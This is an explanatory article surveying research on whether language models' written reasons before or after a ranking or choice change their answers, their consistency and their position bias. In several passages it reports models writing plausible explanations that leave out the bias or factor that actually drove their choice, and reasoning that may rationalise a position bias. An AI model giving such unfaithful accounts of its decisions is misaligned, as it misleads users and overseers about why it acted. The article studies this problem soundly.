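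The topics models write about freely sometimes match the ones they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would prompt similar texts. When the models later chose which questions to answer, they almost always preferred these to questions from Quora. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so the polish of the created questions may explain part of the result.

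Preference reversal is consistent with a single preference plus a systematic bias, for example if asking for a price always adds weight to the payoff. Random errors alone would not explain it, because the errors are so strongly skewed in one direction. To test for this bias, a researcher could estimate it from one set of gambles and check whether correcting for it makes prices and choices agree on another set. If they still disagree, the two formats are probably measuring different things.

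## What happens when the model gives reasons before or after it ranks

People who ask a chatbot to rank five values often ask for its reasons too. An answer-first prompt puts the ranking before the explanation, and a reasons-first prompt does the reverse. A language model writes one token at a time, using the text so far, so the written reasons can influence the ranking only if they come first.

### What the ranking can depend on

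Let x be the question with its list of items, y the ranking and r the text of the reasons. With an answer-first prompt, the probability of a ranking is

P(y | x, request for reasons)

The reasons r are missing from the formula because the model has not written them yet. It cannot go back and change the list afterwards, so the explanation is a text written to fit a list that already exists. (In thinking mode the model reasons before either kind of reply, so this holds only for the explanation the user asked for.)

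The request for reasons can still change the ranking because it is part of the prompt and, like any other change of wording, raises some scores and lowers others. A model asked to justify its list might favour values that are easy to defend, as it might if the prompt used the word "endorse". In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models marked passages of a text as evidence and wrote an explanation in a language that the prompt specified. They marked largely the same passages whether the explanation came first or last, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87. According to the paper, this is because an instruction in the prompt affects everything the model writes, including the parts that come before the explanation.

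Psychologists similarly tell people that they will have to justify an opinion later, to make them weigh the information more carefully. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, having to justify an opinion on an energy law left people's views unchanged, while having to justify their party affiliation moved them towards their party's position. Across that experiment's 15 conditions, no model's changes of opinion correlated strongly with the human ones, so the human results are a poor guide to how the same request affects a model.

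Many chatbots mix the answer-first and reasons-first layouts by attaching a reason to each item, as in "1. Honesty, because trust depends on it. 2. Fairness, because...". The model picks only the first item before writing any reasons. It chooses the second after writing its reason for the first, and a sentence about trust may well make it more likely to rank loyalty second.

With a reasons-first prompt, the probability of a ranking becomes a sum over all the explanations that the model might write:

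P(y | x, request) = Σᵣ P(r | x, request) × P(y | x, request, r)

Suppose that only honesty and kindness compete for first place. The model's reasons are about trust in 70% of runs and about suffering in the other 30%. After reasons about trust it puts honesty first 95% of the time, and after reasons about suffering it puts kindness first 95% of the time. Honesty then comes first in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of runs, and two runs agree on the top value 56% of the time. If an experimenter kept one set of reasons and sampled only the ranking again, agreement would be about 90%. The experimenter would miss most of the randomness, which is now in the choice of reasons.

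According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), reasoning before a verdict can narrow the spread of probability over the possible verdicts. In the example, the model gives its top value a 95% probability at the end of every run, although different runs often end with different values. This matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to judge how close a choice was.

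### New considerations and early favourites

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) gives direct evidence that a model's ranking can depend on the reasons it is shown. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked 713 sets of candidate answers, each accompanied by a rationale, and placed a correct candidate above a wrong one in 65.5% of comparisons. Shuffling the rationales among the candidates while leaving the answers in place lowered this to 48.2%, about the same as guessing. Shuffling the answers instead had half the effect. However, the ranking model had not written these rationales. Its own might influence it less, because they tend to agree with what it would have chosen anyway.

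Giving reasons first can also commit the model to a top choice early. If the explanation opens with "Honesty matters most, because", the model has in effect ranked honesty first before discussing the other four values, even though the layout puts the reasons before the ranking. Every sentence that follows makes it harder to put another value first.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of such after-the-fact reasoning. When Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the source of the bias. Other experimenters interrupted the reasoning partway and found that on knowledge questions the model had often already reached its answer. In the paper's own experiment, a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping with a test question once other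 instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

Both mechanisms are plausible for a ranking of values. If the model only uses its reasons to defend an early favourite, reasons-first rankings should mostly match the direct ones. If giving reasons brings in new considerations, the two should differ, perhaps in a consistent direction.

### An experiment with three formats

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with both kinds of explanation. Three small open models played American survey respondents, each assigned a political party and a housing status (renting, owning with a mortgage or owning outright). The respondents used four-point scales to say how much they supported an affordable-housing project and how they would vote on it, once for a site an eighth of a mile from home and once for a site two miles away.

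The team selected 90 prompts per model and ran each in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. With four answers per prompt, each explanation format gives 360 comparisons with the choice-only answers.

| Model | Answer-first matches direct answer | Reasons-first matches direct answer | Average change in score, reasons-first |
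|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.36 |

Qwen and Gemma barely changed their answers when the explanation came second, so asking for an explanation had little effect by itself. When the explanation came first, about a fifth of Qwen's answers changed and over a third of Gemma's. Every changed answer from Gemma became less supportive of the housing, nearly always by one point. For Phi, 15.3% of answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so the average barely changed.

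Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the model generated every answer separately at a temperature of 0.7. The team ran the direct format only once, so the effect of chance can't be measured directly, but the answer-first column gives a rough limit on it. If a model's most likely direct answer has probability m, answers to another prompt can match its direct answers at most m of the time, while two direct answers match each other at least m² of the time. Gemma's answer-first answers matched its direct answers 98.6% of the time, so two direct runs would agree in at least about 97% of cases. Qwen's matched 96.4% of the time, which puts agreement at about 93% or more. Chance could therefore explain a change in at most about 3% of Gemma's answers and 7% of Qwen's, far less than the 35% and 21% that changed.

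By the same calculation, chance could change up to 37% of Phi's answers, which is more than the 30% observed. Chance probably changes fewer than that. In the study's main experiment, Phi played 80 respondents in each of nine groups, and for at least half of the combinations of group and support question, all 80 gave the same answer. Even so, the effect of giving reasons on Phi remains uncertain.

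Models may raise new considerations when they explain before answering. The share of explanations that mentioned distance was 32 percentage points higher for Qwen when the explanation came first, 34 points higher for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Qwen also wrote more about neighbourhoods and less about affordability, which fits its lower support for the housing. But Gemma's answers changed the most even though its mentions of distance rose the least. Cai and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether the content of the explanations caused the changes.

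These were small models playing a role and answering survey questions, not ranking lists. Many of their answers may also have been near-ties between neighbouring points on the scale. A larger model answering as itself might change its answers less. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a study of questions about images, also found that the effect depends on the model. The order of answer and explanation affected LLaVA's predictions in particular. Replies that gave reasons first were also harder for software to parse.

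### Two meanings of a stable ranking

Suppose a model ranks directly in ten runs, putting value A first in six and value B first in four. When it gives reasons before ranking, it puts B first in all ten runs. Its top choice is now perfectly consistent, but it differs from the top choice in six of the ten direct runs.

The table treats these shares as the model's true probabilities and adds a case in which the reasons always lead to A.

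| Prompt | Repeat agreement on first place | Baseline agreement on first place |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, asked again | 52% | 52% |
| Reasons first, always A | 100% | 60% |
| Reasons first, always B | 100% | 40% |

The expected baseline agreement is 52% if the reasons have no effect. Agreement rises above 52% when the reasons always lead to A, because they strengthen a preference the model already showed, and falls below 52% when they always lead to B, because they replace that preference.

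Neither case shows that the reasons-first ranking is better. Someone who values considered judgments over first reactions, as people often do with human opinions, may prefer it. But presenting it as the ranking behind the model's direct answers would be misleading.

### Ranked lists with and without reasons

No published experiment appears to have asked a chatbot to rank a list of values with and without giving reasons, then repeated both versions with new wordings. There are therefore no figures for how much giving reasons reduces the changes caused by rewording, or for whether a list ranked with reasons stays close to one ranked without them. Existing studies each cover part of the question.

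Several studies rank values either with reasons or without them, but not both. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is morally worse, presents every pair in both orders, and uses a prompt designed to produce a single token, which leaves no room for reasons. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard always asks for a brief reason before the choice. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of reasons, because they also differ in their items and questions. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to shift the value rankings of eight models by six methods: direct instruction, rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. None of these was a plain request for reasons. The rankings of large models moved more easily than those of small ones.

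A post on the forum LessWrong, *do llms have stable preferences*, comes closer. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12, which ranged from inventing a deep-sea creature to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The post pooled five wordings of each question and compared two formats, one in which the model answered freely in up to 1,000 tokens and one in which software forced it to name an option. A Bradley–Terry model then gave each task a rating, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

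Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but some ratings differed in size by more than the statistical uncertainty. The post tentatively suggests that free answers gave the models more chance to reason. Free answers also let the models refuse, which both often did when the two tasks were harmful. The forced format removed both opportunities, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

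Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, varied the request for reasons, though for gambles instead of values. They had 20 models choose between two gambles and give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one, and they asked each question ten times. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices towards the gamble with the higher average payoff. Asking for mathematics often moved them partly back, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 both kinds of explanation moved choices away from the higher payoff. The choices therefore depended on the length and style of the requested reasons as well as on whether reasons were requested. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice.

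Two studies of models as judges suggest that explanations can improve consistency. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts across languages, and translation is an extreme form of rewording. The verdicts agreed more when the prompt also asked for an explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that its judges normally wrote before the verdict. On easier comparisons, the judges' scores and pairwise choices then generally agreed less. On harder ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. These judges assessed the quality of answers, where better reasoning can uncover a real difference, but there may be no such difference to find between honesty and kindness.

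Tests of thinking mode are also relevant, but they can change the instructions along with the mode. For example, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tells models to reply with only a letter when thinking is off and to take their time when it is on.

### Whether the reasons stay the same

If the reasons determine the ranking, a stable ranking should come with fairly stable reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found that verdicts can be far more stable than the reasons given for them. Four models checked 320 short texts, either performance reviews or statements of career goals, against yes-or-no questions. Each model had to give its justification before its verdict, and repeated every check 90 times at temperature zero.

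The verdicts agreed in over 99% of cases. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the key evidence from each, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the justifications whose evidence matched. The table gives the average size of the largest group for some of the questions.

| Question about the text | Share of runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
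| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

Word counts did worst because a language model processes tokens and has no reliable way to count words. It might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, but the verdict is yes both times because both are under 200. The measure treats even 155 and 156 as different reasons. Reasons also varied when the evidence was loosely defined. Many words can make a statement sound action-oriented, so a model might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. When the evidence was a specific item in the text, such as a project example, the models cited the same thing nearly every time.

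A ranking of values resembles the loosely defined cases. A model could put honesty first in every run but justify it by trust in one run and by respect for other people in another. This variation is not necessarily a fault, since a judgment can have several good reasons, but it does suggest that the stated reasons did not determine the ranking. Something that all the runs share, such as an early favourite, probably explains it better.

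Presentation order can also change the reasons. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of research proposals. One proposal in each pair described a published experiment, and the other was a copy with a methodological flaw added. The models had to pick the sounder one in both presentation orders. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order in about 46% of them. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. These rates probably overstate the effect of order on ordinary comparisons, because the team had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders.

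When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order that put the original proposal first. Its reasons in that order were mostly sound. Another model checked them against a description of the flaw and found that Opus 4.6 had identified it in 92% of these cases. The model could therefore identify the flaw, but whether the flaw came up in its reasoning depended on the order. In one example, when the original came first, a model wrote that excluding certain failures from the results "raises a red flag", but when the order was reversed, it praised the same exclusion for solving the problem perfectly.

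Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the original came second. The Opus models showed this most clearly, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed it much less. The reasoning was still longer on pairs where reported confidence was the same in both orders, so the extra length does not fully explain the loss of confidence. Asking for reasons first therefore may not prevent position bias, because the model is still given the list in the same order when it writes its reasons.

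### Whether the stated reasons are the influential ones

A model could also give the same reasons every time and still leave out what influenced it most. In Freedman and Toni's drug and policy choices, the attribute a model named was often not the one that decided the case. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can rank their reasons correctly. Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in eight configurations, recommended one of 13 financial advisors to each of 100 invented clients, whose profiles had 18 features, such as age and financial goals. They also rated the risk of 100 prompts, each containing three or four of eight kinds of risk, such as a harmful request. With every decision, the model listed in order the three factors it said had influenced it most.

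The team then measured each factor's influence in two ways. A factor's necessity is how often the decision changes when only that factor changes. For example, age has high necessity if changing a client's age usually leads to a different advisor. A factor's sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when that factor is kept and the other changeable information is removed.

| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
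|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unlisted factor had higher necessity than a listed one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unlisted factor had higher sufficiency than a listed one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would have an average correlation of zero, so the stated reasons do contain information. But in more than half of the advisor choices, the model left out a factor that mattered more than one it listed. The rates were lower for prompts partly because there was less to omit. A prompt with three or four risks usually has at most one unlisted, while a client profile has 15.

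The two measures of influence, necessity and sufficiency, also gave different orders. For the advisors, the correlation between the two orders of the listed factors was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. "The main reason" for a choice is therefore ambiguous even before the model explains it. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 select its factors. The share of advisor choices for which it omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the factors it did list did not improve steadily.

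It is easier to make a model's reasons repeatable than to make them accurate. When Pawar and colleagues let models name factors in their own words, the top three factors they listed changed a great deal between repeated queries, with an average instability of 0.93 for the advisors. Making the models choose from a fixed list reduced this to 0.24. All the results in the table come from the fixed list, so the frequent omissions occurred even with the more repeatable format.

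## Whether reasoning makes rankings more consistent

Writing reasons might make a model's ranking more stable, even if those reasons leave out what influenced the model most. Researchers have tested this by running the same model with and without reasoning, but they have measured different kinds of consistency. They have checked whether an answer stays the same when they repeat the question, swap the options, paraphrase the question, or improve one option. Reasoning can increase one kind of consistency and reduce another.

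There are two kinds of reasoning. Prompted reasoning is what a model writes because the prompt asks for it. Thinking mode relies on special training, and users can often switch it off.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

A model that prefers ten happy minutes for one person to some other outcome, B, should also prefer ten even happier minutes to B. If it picks B over the happier minutes, its preferences form a circle, because it prefers the happier minutes to the happy ones, the happy ones to B, and B to the happier ones. *Incoherent Values?* tests models for such circles.

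The researchers started from outcomes that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had used in 2025 to argue that larger models have more coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each outcome into a ladder of seven steps, with three weaker versions below the original and three stronger ones above it. On the lowest step of one ladder, a person is faintly content for ten minutes. On the fourth, the person is happy, and on the seventh, happier than ever before. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, after which 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

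Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair and equally often in both presentation orders. For each ladder and alternative, this produces a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The paper illustrates the test with two invented curves.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
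| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because it dips two points at step 5. (With 20 trials, a real dip would be at least five points.) The slides accompanying *Incoherent Values?* show a real failure, in which GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose between ten minutes of happiness for a person and saving an alligator's life. The win rate for happiness fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7.

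The test is so strict that only 61% of curves would pass if each of the six moves up the ladder had an independent 92% chance of avoiding a dip. The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so misreading the ladders was not why they failed.

The test covered six models, each with reasoning off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend.

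| Model | Curves that pass, off | Curves that pass, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

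Consistency improved greatly for the three GPT-5.4 models and slightly for Claude and Nemotron, but it fell for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. The instructions changed along with the reasoning mode, so the new wording may have contributed to any of these changes.

Reasoning also made reliable upward trends rarer in all six models, possibly because more of the curves became flat. A model that always prefers saving the alligator has a win rate of zero at every step, and its curve passes because it never falls. A model that picked at random would have a true win rate of 50% at every step, but its curve would fail more than 99% of the time because of chance dips. Firmer choices can therefore raise the score even if the model responds no better to the improvements.

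A flat curve can be coherent, since someone may reasonably value a life above any ten minutes of happiness, but it is weaker evidence of orderly preferences than a rising one. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this explanation. It had the highest pass rate when reasoning was on, the lowest share of upward trends, and average win rates that the researchers describe as notably flat. The paper does not report how many curves were flat, so the explanation remains conjecture.

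### Judges that think before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that thinking makes a model's verdicts more consistent when the options change places. It tested Qwen 3 4B, a small model with a thinking mode, on pairs of answers from RewardBench, which labels the better answer in each pair. The prompt was the same with thinking on and off. In the table, consistency is the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same after the two answers were swapped.

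| Type of question | Consistency, off | Consistency, on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Average consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code, and accuracy on those questions rose by almost as much as consistency. As in the test with payment deadlines, high accuracy limits position bias. A judge that is right in 96.1% of its verdicts over both orders can contradict itself in at most 7.8% of pairs, but no such limit applies to honesty and kindness.

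Qwen sampled its answers in both modes, so some of the conflicts are due to chance. Thinking may have removed some of these chance conflicts instead of reducing position bias.

Jayarao and colleagues also added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the prompt. When one claimed that 90% of people preferred a particular answer, consistency rose from 86.6% without thinking to 91.8% with it. Thinking did not always help. For example, when the added sentence attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, consistency on the hard chat questions fell slightly with thinking, from 85.7% to 83.7%.

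### Prompted reasoning that strengthened position bias

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got the opposite result with investments. They asked models to choose between two portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Neither is the correct choice, because the answer depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. They described the choices with

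log(P(A) / P(B)) = α + κ(V_A − V_B), where V = μ − βR

Here μ is the expected return in percent, R is the average squared return (higher for riskier portfolios), and β is how strongly the model avoids risk. This is the logistic choice formula again, where α is the position term and κ is the weight of a difference in value.

The main study required models to answer in a single token. In an additional test, four small models explained their reasoning before answering. The last two columns of the table divide the size of α by κ, using the paper's estimates. The result is the largest difference in return, in percentage points, that position can outweigh.

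| Model | α, direct | α, reasoning | κ, direct | κ, reasoning | Outweighed, direct | Outweighed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Reasoning increased κ in all four models, though hardly at all in Gemma, so differences in value had more influence on the choice. But the position term grew by a larger factor in every model, and in Qwen3-8B it also changed direction. Suppose Llama's value for one portfolio is 5 points higher than for the other. The formula predicts that when Llama answers directly, it picks the higher-valued portfolio 59% of the time if that portfolio is listed first and 51% if it is listed second. After reasoning, those rates become 97% and 15%,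 so its choices go from nearly random to nearly fixed, and position mostly determines them.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the position bias instead of correcting it, but they did not examine what the models wrote to test this.

The exact estimates should be treated cautiously because the position term is an average over many pairs of portfolios and depends on which pairs the experimenter chooses. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's term was 0.30 on the main set but about −0.97 on a randomly chosen set, so the term's change of sign with reasoning is weak evidence that reasoning reversed the bias. The estimates with reasoning also have no published margins of error.

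The measurement could also inflate both α and κ if it uses scores from the end of an explanation. By then, a model has often already named its choice, which makes that option's score extremely high. The ratio between α and κ is less sensitive to this problem, and it rose in every model.

### Firmer choices and less biased choices

If reasoning multiplies the gap between two items and the position term by the same number, it acts like a lower temperature, making choices firmer but no less dependent on position. Reasoning reduces the influence of position only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the position term does.

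The table starts with the earlier honesty and kindness example, where the scaled gap was 0.5 and the position term was 1, and then shows two hypothetical effects of reasoning. Repeat agreement is the average for the two presentation orders, and the last column gives the chance that the model picks the same item before and after the items swap positions.

| | Scaled gap | Position term | Better item wins when first | Better item wins when second | Repeat agreement | Same item after a swap |
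|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 62% | 42% |
| Reasoning raises both | 1.5 | 2.5 | 98% | 27% | 79% | 28% |
| Reasoning raises only the gap | 1.5 | 1 | 92% | 62% | 69% | 60% |

When reasoning raises both terms, the model repeats its answer more often, but it is less likely to keep the same choice when the options swap positions. An experimenter who only repeated the question would find 79% agreement for this model and 69% for the one whose position term stayed at 1, and would rate this model as more consistent, but a swap test would rank the two the other way around.

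A language model judge can agree closely with itself on repeat runs and still have strong position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 models that compared pairs of answers, and measured repeat reliability for 16 of them. On one widely used set of conversations, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the largest position bias, as the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

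Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning would have a position bias below 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4. The team had suppressed the models' reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the result shows only that models trained to reason can still have a noticeable bias when they answer directly. It does not show that reasoning before answering fails to reduce the bias.

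The earlier experiment with gambles and their prices also separates firmness from bias. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the conflict that random variation could explain fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6, while the part due to the systematic difference between choices and prices fell by only about a fifth.

### Writing out comparisons before a list

How a model reasons may matter as much as whether it reasons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested the effect of prompting GPT-4o and three smaller models from 2023 and 2024 to reason. Having the models explain briefly before picking the better of two answers made severe position bias more common.

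In some cases, verdicts varied much less after an explanation. With the two possible verdicts scored as 0 and 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts on RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.318 to 0.215. These figures measure the spread after a single explanation, so they overstate how repeatable the whole process is.

Firmer and more biased verdicts can still be more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 59% to 69% when it was prompted to reason, based on its most likely verdict in each order and with conflicting verdicts treated as ties. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 90% to 88%.

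The paper's result for lists was different. GPT-4o ranked several answers in a single prompt, either directly or after writing down which answer in each pair was better. Position bias was greatest in the direct lists, smaller in the lists that followed written comparisons, and smallest in the comparisons themselves. Writing out the comparisons seems to have made the final ranking depend less on the order in which the answers were presented.

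However, the direct lists matched the reference judgments more closely in all three sets of answers. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order for each kind of list.

| Set of answers | List after comparisons | Direct list |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| RM-Bench | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| MT-Bench | 83.7% | 86.8% |

GPT-4o produced the reference judgments for Nectar, so that row measures agreement between two GPT-4o methods rather than accuracy. The method with less position bias still produced the worse rankings when the Nectar row is excluded.

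The written comparisons gave verdicts without explanations, which may be why they did not strengthen position bias as the prose explanations did. A model that has to compare every pair must consider each item several times, whereas one that writes free prose can choose a favourite early and then justify it. The paper doesn't test whether this is the reason. With this method, the model would write ten comparisons of the five values before ranking them.

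### Moral judgments and paraphrases

There is much less evidence on paraphrases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking off and on, three times each. The scenarios included ten pairs that each described one situation in two different wordings. The table shows how many of these pairs got the same majority verdict for both wordings, and how often thinking changed a model's majority verdict across all 100 scenarios.

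| Model | Same verdict on both wordings, off | Same verdict on both wordings, on | Verdicts changed by thinking | Average length of thinking, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8% | 912 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6% | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9% | 2,639 |

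In total, the models were consistent on 48 of 50 pairs without thinking and 46 of 50 with it. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance, and the models were already so consistent without thinking that it had little room to help. Many of the scenarios are variations on famous thought experiments, such as the runaway trolley, so the models may have learned the usual answers in training. Ranking values of similar importance would be a harder test.

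In the experiment on moral verdicts, models gave the same verdict with and without thinking on 91% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the model. But in the housing survey, giving a brief explanation before the answer changed over a third of Gemma's choices. The moral verdicts allowed only two answers and the housing survey allowed four, which probably explains part of the difference.

Thinking changed the models' stated reasons more often than their verdicts. Each model labelled its answer with an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences. Thinking changed the most common label in 9% to 19% of scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it changed the label in 9% of scenarios and the verdict in 1%.

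In another part of the test, Madur varied details such as a person's nationality, race or age. Verdicts were inconsistent in nine of the 50 combinations of model and situation without thinking, and in five with it. This suggests that thinking helps, but the test covered only ten situations.

Thinking also seemed to make the models agree more with each other. On the 21 scenarios where their majority verdicts had differed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of that increase would probably have occurred even without thinking, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement, and chance disagreements tend to disappear when measured again. On the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed without thinking, agreement could only fall, and with thinking a model dissented on four of them.

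The amount of reasoning with "thinking on" varies widely between models, as the last column shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5-397B wrote 80 times as much. Claude's verdicts may therefore have stayed steady only because it barely reasoned. Some models also reason a little with thinking "off". Madur left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because the service requires at least some reasoning. If the same was true in Norman and colleagues' audit, then Gemini, the only one of the three reasoning models to meet the predicted limit on position bias, was also the only one that still reasoned a little, though with one model this could be a coincidence.

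### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies differ in both the reasoning they used and the consistency they measured.

| Study | Reasoning | What changed in the question | Effect on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incoherent Values?* | Thinking mode | One item became better or worse | Higher in five of six models |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Thinking mode | Order of two answers | Higher |
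| Buchanan and Foster | Prompted explanation | Order of two portfolios | Stronger position bias in four models |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | Prompted explanation | Order of two answers | Severe position bias more common |
| The same paper | Written comparisons | Order of a list | Less position bias |
| Madur | Thinking mode | Wording | No detectable change |

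Model size does not explain the pattern. Qwen 3 4B became more consistent when thinking was enabled, although it is smaller than all four models whose position bias grew in the portfolio study. In the ladder study, GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the smallest model, Nano, gained the most from reasoning.

A model can still be too small to benefit much from thinking. On the hard chat questions, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 0.6B only from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is still worse than guessing. Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency only for the 4B model, so the effect of thinking on the 0.6B model's position bias is unknown.

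The kind of reasoning fits the results better. Position bias grew in both studies that asked for a prose explanation, and fell in the one that switched a thinking mode on and off. Training for thinking mode usually rewards correct final answers, so it may teach a model to check both options before deciding, while a prompted explanation may only justify the first option that looks good. This is conjecture, because the studies also used different models and tasks. Trained reasoning doesn't always make choices consistent, either. GLM-4.5-Hybrid passed fewer ladder tests with thinking on, and Claude Opus 4.6 often changed its choice between research proposals when their order changed, even though it reasoned first.

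Closeness in value is the explanation with the best direct evidence, though most of that evidence comes from models that answered without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster grouped pairs of portfolios by how close they were in value and showed each pair in both orders to seven open models. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models' choice depended on position in none of 1,260 pairs. It depended on position in 14% of the pairs that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and in 42% of the pairs that the models should have valued equally. The logistic formula predicts this pattern for near-ties.

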